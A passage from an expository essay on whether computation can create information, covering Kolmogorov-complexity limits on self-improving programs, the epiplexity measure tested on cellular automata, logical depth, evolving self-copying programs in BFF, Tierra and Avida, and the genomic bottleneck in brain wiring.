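Here log₂ n is roughly the number of binary digits in n. The millionth version therefore needs only about 20 bits more than the first, plus a few to mark where the number ends and to describe the loop. Applying the general inequality at every step gives a much looser limit, because it allows a fixed number of extra bits, c, for each of the million versions.

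A machine can output a machine more complex than itself, contrary to a stronger claim that Yampolskiy also reports. McCabe (2008) quotes Peter de Blanc's counterexample of a machine that copies itself but adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one, so some descendants must be more complex. However, all the added complexity is in the model number, so the example is consistent with Mahoney's bound.

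Yampolskiy takes the bound to mean that a self-improver could gain very little knowledge in practice. That conclusion assumes that a program has to be more complex to be more capable. Yudkowsky rejects this assumption in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. A program that adds random bits to itself becomes more complex but no better at solving problems. A more capable program can also be simpler. One commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a LessWrong post about the same objection, compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them, while the other uses a parabola, which needs only the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. The parabola predicts better and takes less space to write down.

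Yudkowsky also imagines a program that simulates an artificial biology, runs a tournament among 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program that specifies the tournament, because the specification already determines which organism wins. Still, the winner seems to have something the specification lacks, because nobody has the organism until somebody runs the tournament.

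### The AlphaZero puzzle

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that a short program can implement the learning algorithm. The trained network has tens of millions of weights, which encode knowledge such as openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces in different positions. AlphaZero does use random numbers, but if a generator produces them from a fixed seed, the whole process is deterministic and the inequalities apply. In that case, the inequalities imply that the megabytes of chess knowledge contain hardly any information beyond what is in the short program.

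The LessWrong discussion illustrates the problem by comparing AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. The two have the same source code except for the few characters that give the number of games, so their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most about 66 bits. But only the second is useful to someone who wants a strong opponent now. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long the shortest program takes to run, so by this measure having the trained network is equivalent to having the code that would eventually produce it.

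A short program can also play perfect chess by looking ahead through every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best move, a method called minimax. So a perfect player has very low Kolmogorov complexity, probably lower than that of many mediocre players. Nobody has run this program from the opening position because there are far too many continuations. AlphaZero's network is a much longer program that plays very well in a reasonable time.

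### Information for an observer in a hurry

Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures go wrong because they assume an observer with unlimited computing time. Their alternative starts from the idea that a good explanation of some data should be short and should also leave little unexplained. Take any program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X. Its total cost in bits is

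|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data for someone who already has the program, the same penalty that developers use to train language models. The *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X), is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of these terms among programs that finish within a time limit T. The *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), is the bits that this program leaves unexplained. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that an observer with limited time can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

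Suppose the task is to predict a million cells of Life after many steps, given the starting patterns. Three programs are available, with invented sizes:

| What the program does | Running time | Length (bits) | Left unexplained (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every cell as a coin flip | Short | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Recognises gliders, blocks and common collisions | Medium | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
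| Applies the rules step by step | Long | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

An observer with very little time can run only the coin-flip program, so the epiplexity is 100 bits and nearly everything looks random. With somewhat more time, the observer can run the glider program, which gives a smaller total, and the epiplexity rises to 50,000 bits. With enough time to apply the rules, the epiplexity of the same data falls to 1,000 bits and nothing looks random. More time can never raise the total, because every program that met the old time limit also meets the new one, but it can raise or lower the epiplexity.

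Under this definition, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the Shannon entropy of the string is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to feasible computation, the time-bounded entropy, which measures apparent randomness, is close to the full length of the string, while the epiplexity, which measures structure, is close to zero.

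Structure is harder to produce. Finzi and colleagues advise people who make synthetic training data to avoid procedures that a short, fast program can undo, because such a program limits how much information the procedure can add. But the pseudorandom generator is also hard to undo, so a procedure can follow this advice and still produce nothing that anyone could learn.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post that explains the paper, gives an example from mathematics. A short program could generate every string of symbols and keep those that the proof checker Lean accepts, so the collection of all checkable theorems has a very short description. A mathematician with limited time needs a longer description, containing the lemmas and methods that come up repeatedly.

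### Three rules and 100 million tokens

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on three of Wolfram's 256 one-dimensional rules, which are about equally simple. Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. Under rule 30, it takes its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is live. Under rule 54, it flips its own state if at least one neighbour is live and otherwise keeps it.

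For each rule, they trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would become 48 steps later. They first ran the automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row so that the networks would not train on the atypical early stages. The measurements are for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

Nobody can search through all possible programs for the best one, so the researchers estimated epiplexity from the training itself. The simplest method uses the loss, which is the average penalty per token. It adds up the difference between the current loss and the final loss over every token of training. If the loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.5 bits over 10 million tokens, the average difference is 0.25 bits and the estimate is 2.5 million bits. If the loss makes the same steady fall in the first 10,000 tokens and then stays flat, the estimate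 is only 2,500 bits. If it never falls, the estimate is zero.

This method is partly heuristic, so for the automata they used a stricter, slower one. A second network learns from samples the first generates, and the estimate is roughly the total number of extra bits the second network needs to encode those samples over training. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, although the simpler one tends to give figures several times larger.

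Rule 15 produced little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. After 48 steps each cell's value has flipped an even number of times, so the final row is the starting row moved 48 places to the right, with cells that move off the right end reappearing at the left. The networks learned this almost at once. With rule 30 the loss did not fall at all, so the data had nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the researchers used more computing power, so the data had moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

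An observer with unlimited time would see no such differences, because a short program can predict every cell exactly for each of the three rules. The results match Wolfram's classes, where rule 15 is in class 2, rule 30 in class 3 and rule 54 in class 4. Rules 30 and 54 differ only in which cell gets flipped, but the same amount of computation produced noise with rule 30 and learnable structure with rule 54.

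### When more computing power makes the structure disappear

In a second experiment, on rule 54 alone, Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the row after 64 steps. One kind of model had to give the final row directly. The other, which they call looped, wrote out 16 rows on the way there, one for every four steps, and used each to work out the next. (They also tried writing out 2, 4 or 8 rows, but this had no advantage over predicting the final row directly.)

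With little computing power, the direct models did better. As computing power increased, their predictions improved and their epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain point, the looped models became the better choice, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The looped models had probably learned the rule and were applying it, as in the last row of the table above. The direct models could not do this, and had to rely on a growing stock of facts about travelling patterns and what happens when they collide.

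This last part is inferred from losses and code lengths, and it would be more convincing if somebody had found the collision rules inside the networks. But it helps explain why Bedau's definition of emergence and the coarse-graining test led to nearly opposite conclusions about Life in the previous section. An observer needs to learn about gliders to predict well only if there isn't time to simulate every cell.

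Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence. They compare two observers, one with far more time than the other. They call a system emergent if both observers find the same amount of structure in a single step, but over many steps the observer with less time has to learn more than the other, and this difference grows without limit as the system gets larger. They think Life meets the definition but have not proved it, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the behaviour.

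They also think the sudden drop is unusual. For text, images and other natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure at any realistic scale. In principle, a short program that simulates the laws of physics might account for all of this data, but no physical observer could run it.

### Learning a method that the source does not use

A model can also learn a method that the process behind its data never used. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery and has to predict the culprit's name just before the detective reveals it. To do this well, the model has to reason from the clues. The author may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, without ever doing that reasoning.

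Their experiment replaces the novel with sequences made from eight symbols. A random table gives the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and a simple program uses it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model is given the table with the entries for some symbols missing. For symbols whose entries are present, it only has to look up the probabilities, as the generating program does. For the others, it has to estimate the probabilities from what has followed those symbols so far. The trained models reached the loss expected from doing both. Epiplexity was also higher when between one and seven symbols were missing than when none or all eight were, because with none or all missing the model needs only one of the two methods.

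The models learned to estimate missing probabilities from the sequences, since the generating program contains no method for doing so. This was possible because predicting data can be harder than producing them. The result does not establish the stronger claim that a model can have an ability that nothing in its training data could have taught it. Rogers and Luccioni found no evidence for that claim.

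In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells. The models still learned to make the best possible predictions, but the computing power this took grew exponentially with h, as if they were trying all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells. The researchers tested up to five hidden cells.

### How much weight the theory can bear

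The main theorems about pseudorandom strings and the existence of structured data assume that there are one-way functions, which are quick to compute but which no fast program can reverse except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, because finding the primes from their product seems to be hard. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

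Even with this assumption, the theory guarantees very little structure. Under the theorem, some data with n bits have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. For a million bits, this is on the order of 20 bits, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge is very modest. The evidence that simple processes can produce large amounts of structure therefore comes from experiments, and no theorem accounts for the megabytes in AlphaZero's network.

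The experimental figures depend on the kind of model used. The definition covers all programs that meet the time limit, but the researchers used transformers with a standard training algorithm, and a shorter program may always exist. They think the resulting errors are too small to change the order of datasets that are far apart, which seems reasonable for rules 15, 30 and 54. But the looped models give reason for caution, because changing how the models laid out their work made much of the measured structure disappear.

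Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated financial crises and notes that a risk model can learn a lot from the simulator's output if it does not have the code, but that the output's epiplexity can collapse once the model has it. The measure also leaves out the resources used in learning. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) observes that epiplexity is the amount of structure present in principle, regardless of how a learner extracts it. Training networks to seek out data rich in structure would require a signal that takes little compute for each batch of data, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally provides one.

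Finally, structure need not be useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format gave higher epiplexity because guessing the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. After some further training, the models that had learned from the harder format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, so people still have to find out whether what it learned helps with the task they care about.

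### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett had already proposed a measure based on computing time, called *logical depth*, in 1988. An object's logical depth is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. The definition allows nearly shortest programs because the very shortest might save only one bit yet run far more slowly, which would change the depth enormously.

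A million alternating digits are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the shortest program more or less contains the flips and only has to print them. AlphaZero's trained network is probably deep. Its shortest known description is the training program, which takes thousands of hours to run on specialised chips. The network would not be deep if an equally short program could print the weights in a few seconds, but nobody expects to find one.

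Depth therefore captures the large amount of computation that went into AlphaZero's network, which Kolmogorov complexity misses. But depth counts computational steps and doesn't measure how much can be learned from the result. It also doesn't depend on who is looking at the object. The output of a good pseudorandom generator is shallow because a short program (the generator with its seed) produces it quickly, but someone without the seed cannot find that program and sees only noise. Finzi and colleagues consider it a flaw that all the older measures of structure ignore the observer, since a learning system is always in the position of the person without the seed.

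### What computation can supply and what it cannot

The inequalities at the start of this section still hold, and for some kinds of information they settle the question. If somebody flips a coin and hides it, you cannot work out how it landed. According to the LessWrong discussion, a more intelligent successor that you built couldn't work it out either. You can only find out if someone can see the coin or it leaves some trace. The same is true of the number plate in the blurred photograph, and of any other fact that you can't determine from what you already know.

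Other facts follow from what you already know, but you have not worked them out, which was Turing's point against Lovelace. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero needed no information beyond those rules. Most of mathematics is like this too. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where deterministic processing of data adds no information in the absolute sense but can make hidden structure available to observers with limited computing power.

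New structure in a system can come from computation or from the environment, and whether a limit applies depends on which. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses a separate measure for each source. The data-processing inequality limits the first measure, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its particular environment, but computation can increase the second, epiplexity. A language model draws on both sources, since its training text contains facts about the world and a long computation turns them into something the model can use. Developers can add computation by training on model-generated text, which often helps, although too much of it can make a model worse.

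Mahoney's bound covers only systems that are closed to their environment. Most proposals for self-improving AI involve open systems, which could read, run experiments or ask people questions. Closed systems do face one absolute limit, set by their complexity, on solving Turing's problem of telling whether a program ever stops. If a solver answers correctly for all programs up to a certain size, that size cannot exceed the solver's own complexity by more than a small constant.

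Yudkowsky accepts this limit but thinks it is too remote to matter. With unlimited time and memory, a program of a few hundred bits might simulate a universe in which civilisations arise and do mathematics for trillions of years, and the limit would apply to all of them together. He also doubts that opening the system would help with this problem. If a light in the sky flashed the correct answers, you would have no reason to trust it unless you could already check them.

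For a real system, the choice between the two sources often depends on which is more practical. The laws of quantum mechanics determine how a large molecule will behave in water, so in principle a computer could work it out without any laboratory data. In practice the exact calculation requires too much computation, but a chemist can put the molecule in water and measure its behavior.

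## Self-copying programs and selection

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and it seems that it has to be, because it needs instructions for every piece of what it builds, plus the equipment to carry them out. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complicated. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann tried to resolve this by designing a machine that could build another like itself.

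### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann's *The general and logical theory of automata* (1948) describes a machine floating in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. The machine has three units. A constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts. A copier duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the result is a second complete machine that can do the same.

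This design avoids an infinite regress. A description that covered everything in the offspring would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Von Neumann's description covers only the three units, and the offspring gets its own description from the copier. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a quine, a program that prints its own source code, works the same way. Cells also use their DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that von Neumann separated the two uses before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

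The description can also include an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to that part gives the offspring a different device, and they pass the change on. A change to the part that describes the copier or the constructor usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted to use reproduction and evolution to produce complex machines that could solve real problems.

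Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. In lectures the following year, which Zhang and colleagues quote, he called this level a "critical size" and said that above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but he never calculated it and had no precise definition of complication. The number also depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that anyone who counts whole organisms as parts has assumed what they set out to explain. A milder form of this warning applies to computer experiments, which often include a ready-made instruction for copying data.

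A system that can run any program does not necessarily allow self-reproduction. Cotler and colleagues proved this with a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which computing "heads" move along a row of cells and mark the cells they leave. A head halts if it meets another head or another head's marks. A single head can carry out any computation, but heads cannot pass information to each other, and no pattern can keep producing working copies of itself. Nobody knows whether Rule 110 allows self-reproduction.

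Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving language models face a similar threshold. They suggest that a model must simulate its own workings well enough to find and fix its faults, or its attempts at self-improvement will stall or make it worse. They show that a program can simulate and modify its own source code, but they assume that it already has a verifier to evaluate the changes, and building the verifier is the hard part.

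Von Neumann's design shows that descendants can be more complex than their ancestors, but the extra complexity comes from random changes and may not be useful. Some process must still separate the useful changes from the rest.

### A soup of random programs

Von Neumann worked out his machine by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for self-copying programs that nobody had designed. They started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, increase or decrease a byte by one, and repeat a loop. Most of a byte's 256 possible values do nothing, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average.

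In each round, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the 128 bytes as a single program for a limited number of steps. Instructions and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The simulation then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. It also mutates a few bytes at random, but it has no fitness function to score or reward programs.

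In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One such program uses the loop `[{.>]`. The `{` moves the writing pointer one place left, `.` copies a byte to it, `>` moves the reading pointer one place right, and the brackets repeat these steps. The writing pointer starts at the beginning of the joined programs, so moving left wraps it around to the far end, and it fills the partner's space backwards. The copy still works because the program's instructions read the same in both directions.

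Selection begins once a program can copy itself, although nobody has defined fitness. A program that writes itself over its partner leaves two copies, and each can do the same in the next round. Starting from one program, 17 doublings would fill the soup. In practice, a new copier is fragile, because half the time it is second in its pair and the first program may destroy it. When the researchers added one handwritten copier to a random soup, copiers took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Without it, this happened in 3 of 1,000 runs.

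The last figure suggests that copiers were rarely present at the start. Takeovers were about as common without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, and less because of random starts and mutations.

The choice of programming language strongly affects whether self-copying programs arise. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and then may jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the researchers could write is 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Handwritten copiers spread readily in both versions, but no copier arose from random programs, even after billions of executions.

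### Finding copiers and spreading them

The 2024 experiments could detect copiers only after they had taken over, when the soup suddenly became much easier to compress. Two years later, some of the same researchers had a test for individual programs. The test pairs a program with random noise, runs them together, pairs the offspring with new noise, and continues for five generations. If most bytes still match across several independent lines of descent, the program counts as a copier.

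Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used this test to compare the soup with simpler ways of producing programs:

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Pairing and running programs, as in the soup | 5 million |
| Choosing every byte uniformly at random | 29 million |
| Choosing bytes as often as the soup writes them shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
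| Choosing an instruction half the time and another byte half the time | 450,000 |
| The same, but counting the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times faster than uniform sampling, but much slower than sampling from a hand-tuned distribution. The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two pointers to start exactly one program length apart, so the program needs no extra code to line them up.

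Sampling whole programs changes many more bytes than a typical interaction does, so the researchers also tried mutating each byte with a probability between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, similar to the soup's own rate of change. This took between 200 million and 950 million programs with uniformly chosen bytes, and between 520,000 and 1.9 million with the best tuned distribution. Pairing is therefore a far better search than uniform mutation, but a worse one than mutation with the tuned distribution, which gives a small hint about which bytes matter. The hint comes from people who know the language, but its effect shows that much of the difficulty was a shortage of instructions.

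Knierim and colleagues also tested whether copiers must be built in stages from pieces that programs had copied earlier. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Copiers still appeared, somewhat later under the tightest limits that allowed any joining, but they no longer took over. Pairing programs therefore matters mainly because it lets copiers spread. A random process that acts on each program separately can produce a copier but gives it no way to multiply.

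These experiments used a different dialect of BFF, in which the copy instruction also moves the reading pointer, so the counts do not apply directly to the 2024 runs, though other dialects gave very similar results. The experiments weaken the earlier conclusion that interaction between programs is an especially good way to discover copiers. They do not cast doubt on the takeovers, which happened without a fitness function.

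### Tierra and Avida

Earlier researchers wrote the first self-copying program themselves instead of searching for one. The biologist Thomas Ray began his Tierra simulation with an 80-instruction program that copied itself, with occasional errors, in a limited memory. *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the smallest descendant had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster. Parasites evolved that lacked working copying code and used a neighbour's. Hosts that were immune to parasites then evolved, as did "hyper-parasites" that stole energy. Ray had not written or targeted any of these types, and he said he "had no idea" that Tierra would produce them all.

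But everything in Tierra evolved because it helped a program to reproduce. Code that did arithmetic, for instance, would only have made a program slower to copy. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes how Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown changed this in 1993 with Avida, a system that gives programs extra computing time for completing tasks. A program with more computing time copies itself sooner, so the experimenter can choose which abilities help a program reproduce.

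In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how programs evolve a function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction was "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nand operations, correctly combined. The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could copy itself, but it could not perform any logic function, and no single mutation would have given it even the simplest one.

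The researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. Performing the simplest doubled a program's speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it. But no particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions, in 36 different combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

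Intermediate rewards can make a search much shorter. Suppose a task requires 20 switches to be in the right positions. Guessing all 20 at once takes about a million attempts on average. If each correct switch brings its own reward, you can flip them one at a time, keep the flips that help, and finish after 20 tests.

In Avida, complex functions sometimes evolved by way of harmful mutations. In one population traced in detail, EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared too. The same was true of a harmful mutation in two other populations. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have blocked these paths to EQU. Some AI systems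 that rewrite their own code keep archives of weaker versions for a similar reason.

Even with rewards in place, experimenters can't always predict what will evolve. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes Avida programs that evolved a way to count their own steps. The researchers had not designed the experiment to require a measure of distance, and they called the result "initially a complete surprise".

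### Why innovation stops

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things indefinitely. Life on Earth seems to have done this for billions of years, but digital worlds tend to run out of novelty. One reason in Avida is that programs can exhaust the functions the environment rewards. The final program in the population that Lenski and colleagues traced performed all nine. In Tierra, programs could gain by getting shorter, but a program can lose only so many instructions before it can no longer copy itself.

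In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran what were probably the first experiments in artificial evolution, on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His organisms were groups of numbers in a row of 512 cells. The numbers copied themselves to other cells, changed when they collided and helped each other reproduce. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* that parasites and self-repairing organisms appeared, but that worlds with a single rule everywhere did not keep evolving. Activity lasted longer when different patches of the world had different rules.

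One remedy is to let organisms become part of each other's environment. If parasites and hosts adapt to each other, the problem each side has to solve keeps changing. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that hosts in Avida evolved more complex traits when they coevolved with parasites. Barricelli thought that separate organisms had to combine into larger ones before evolution could get far. Ashford and colleagues have begun to repeat and extend his experiments.

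Another approach is to run many linked populations with different tasks. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) split 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 populations and gave each population a different polynomial, such as a quadratic, to calculate. The programs used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor that cannot multiply in one step. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself using its own code.

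Copying and calculating evolved together, though at first copying interfered with calculating. The earliest copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later copiers used a Z80 instruction that moves a whole block of data, which took only a few bytes and left room for calculations. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a different compact copier built around a loop. In both cases, pressure to solve tasks sped up the shift to compact copiers.

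When the populations were completely separate, they solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. They did far better when programs chose a partner from the whole soup 5% of the time, but too much mixing made the results worse. Runs that put all 524,288 programs to work on one polynomial at a time never solved more than 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest.

Partial credit for numerically close answers did not help either. A program whose answer is off by one may need completely different code to get it right. Rewards for simpler functions were decisive in Avida, where the code for a simpler function may be reusable in a harder one. The useful intermediate tasks were not obvious in advance. A curriculum that went from easier to harder polynomials did markedly worse on quadratics and cubics than one based on the routes that solutions had taken between populations.

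Innovation stopped here too. The programs had only 32 bytes and could not cooperate on a task. With 64 populations, some evolved ways to calculate polynomials up to the sixth degree, but every task was still a polynomial that the researchers had chosen.

### What selection adds to iteration

Iteration alone can produce a glider gun in the Game of Life if the right pattern happens to form, but one gun does not make a second more likely. A self-copying program has to arise only once. Its copies can then spread, and each copy is another chance for a new change to build on earlier ones. This is how EQU could come to depend on 35 instructions without all 35 having to appear at once.

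If the random numbers in Avida come from a fixed seed, its evolved programs are a product of computation alone, like AlphaZero's knowledge of chess. Producing them can take a lot of computation. The equivalent process in biology took billions of years of failed variants, which is one objection to judging how hard it is to build a brain by the size of the genome alone.

The experimenters also supplied a good deal. They chose the language in every case, and SUBLEQ shows that a poor choice can prevent copiers from arising. They wrote the first copier in Tierra and Avida. Where programs learned to do something besides reproduce and exploit each other, the experimenters usually chose the tasks and always built the verifier that checked the answers.

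Programs may not need to evolve the ability to copy themselves in order to solve problems. Cicala and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the simulation copied programs automatically and exactly. Solutions then spread between populations along fewer routes, but the programs solved more of the hard tasks because they could use all 32 bytes for the calculation.

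## How a small genome can build a large brain

Von Neumann's self-copying machine worked from a complete description of the machine it was building. The human genome cannot describe a brain in that way, because a list of the brain's connections would be hundreds of thousands of times longer than the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Yet a colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, so genomes must produce much useful wiring without listing each connection.

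### Counting the bits

Each position in DNA holds one of four possible base pairs, and a choice among four takes 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 10^10 neurons. Suppose that each makes 10^4 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. To record where a synapse leads, you have to single out one neuron among 10^10, which takes log₂ 10^10, or about 33 bits. The whole list therefore takes

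10^10 neurons × 10^4 synapses × 33 bits ≈ 3.3 × 10^15 bits,

or a little over 400 terabytes. That is roughly 500,000 times what the genome can hold.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of where the synapses lead takes about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. Its genome of about 100 million base pairs can hold 25 megabytes. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the wiring is also largely the same from one worm to the next, so the genome could in principle contain the whole list.

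The fruit fly lies in between. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a wiring diagram with 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million connected pairs. At 17 bits per connection, a list of these connections would take about 32 megabytes. The fly's genome has about 180 million base pairs and can hold about 45 megabytes, so the list would fit but would fill about 70% of the genome.

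Published totals for the human brain differ because people count different neurons and write the list in different ways. Zador counts the whole brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^3 synapses per neuron. De Domenico (2025) also considers two less compact formats in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*. One gives every possible connection its own bit, and the other uses 64-bit labels, as a computer might.

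The calculation above also wastes bits by recording the order of each neuron's 10,000 targets, which doesn't affect the wiring. Ignoring the order saves about 118,000 of the 332,000 bits per neuron and reduces the total to 267 terabytes. This is close to the 260 terabytes that Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) give in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

| What the list records | Neurons | Bits | Terabytes |
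|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no for every possible connection | 10^11 | 10^22 | 1.25 billion |
| 64-bit labels | 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1,600 |
| The shortest label for each target, whole brain | 10^11 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 460 |
| The shortest label for each target, cortex only | 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^15 | 415 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the targets | 10^10 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 267 |

*Lost in translation* mentions a much lower estimate of 10^14 bits, which allows one bit per synapse, too little to record where each synapse leads.

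### What the two totals measure

The 775 megabytes are an upper limit. The genome would carry that much information only if every base pair mattered and none were predictable from the others, and some of that information would still be for building the rest of the body. Genome size is also a poor guide to complexity. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than the human one.

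The 267 terabytes are also an upper limit, because that is enough to specify any possible wiring diagram with that many connections. Real brains have regularities that shorten the description, such as neurons connecting mostly to others nearby. The Kolmogorov complexity of a real brain's wiring could therefore be much lower, though nobody knows by how much. The list of connections also leaves out their strengths and the properties of the cells, which affect what a brain does.

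So neither figure measures how much useful content a brain or a genome has. But there are at most 2^(6.2 billion) different genomes of human length and vastly more possible wiring diagrams, so almost none of those diagrams could have its own genome. The genome must rely on rules that produce many connections at once, and on sources of information outside the DNA.

### Rules that wire many neurons at once

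A rule can be much shorter than the network it produces. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, although Zador concedes that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting.

Repeated modules are more promising. Suppose a module has 1,000 neurons, each connected to 100 others within it. Listing these 100,000 connections takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Ten million copies would contain 10^10 neurons and 10^12 connections, and the only extra instruction is to repeat the module. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and the parts that handle sight and hearing have similar wiring. But copying a module does not connect it to the right places elsewhere in the brain. Shuvaev and colleagues add that identical modules cannot encode specialised knowledge, such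 as how to build a web.

Connecting particular cells requires some way to tell them apart. In 1963 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed that neurons carry chemical identification tags, and biologists have since found many cell-surface proteins that work this way. Because the tags can be combined, a few of them can label many types of cell. Ten proteins, each either present or absent, could distinguish 1,024 types.

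Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, tested how few proteins it takes to change a connection. A fruit fly has about 50 types of smell-sensing neuron, each connecting to its own type of partner neuron. The researchers chose a type that detects a male pheromone and normally discourages males from courting other males. They changed the levels of five surface proteins in these neurons so that the neurons repelled their usual partners more and a different type less, and no longer matched their usual partners' attractive proteins.

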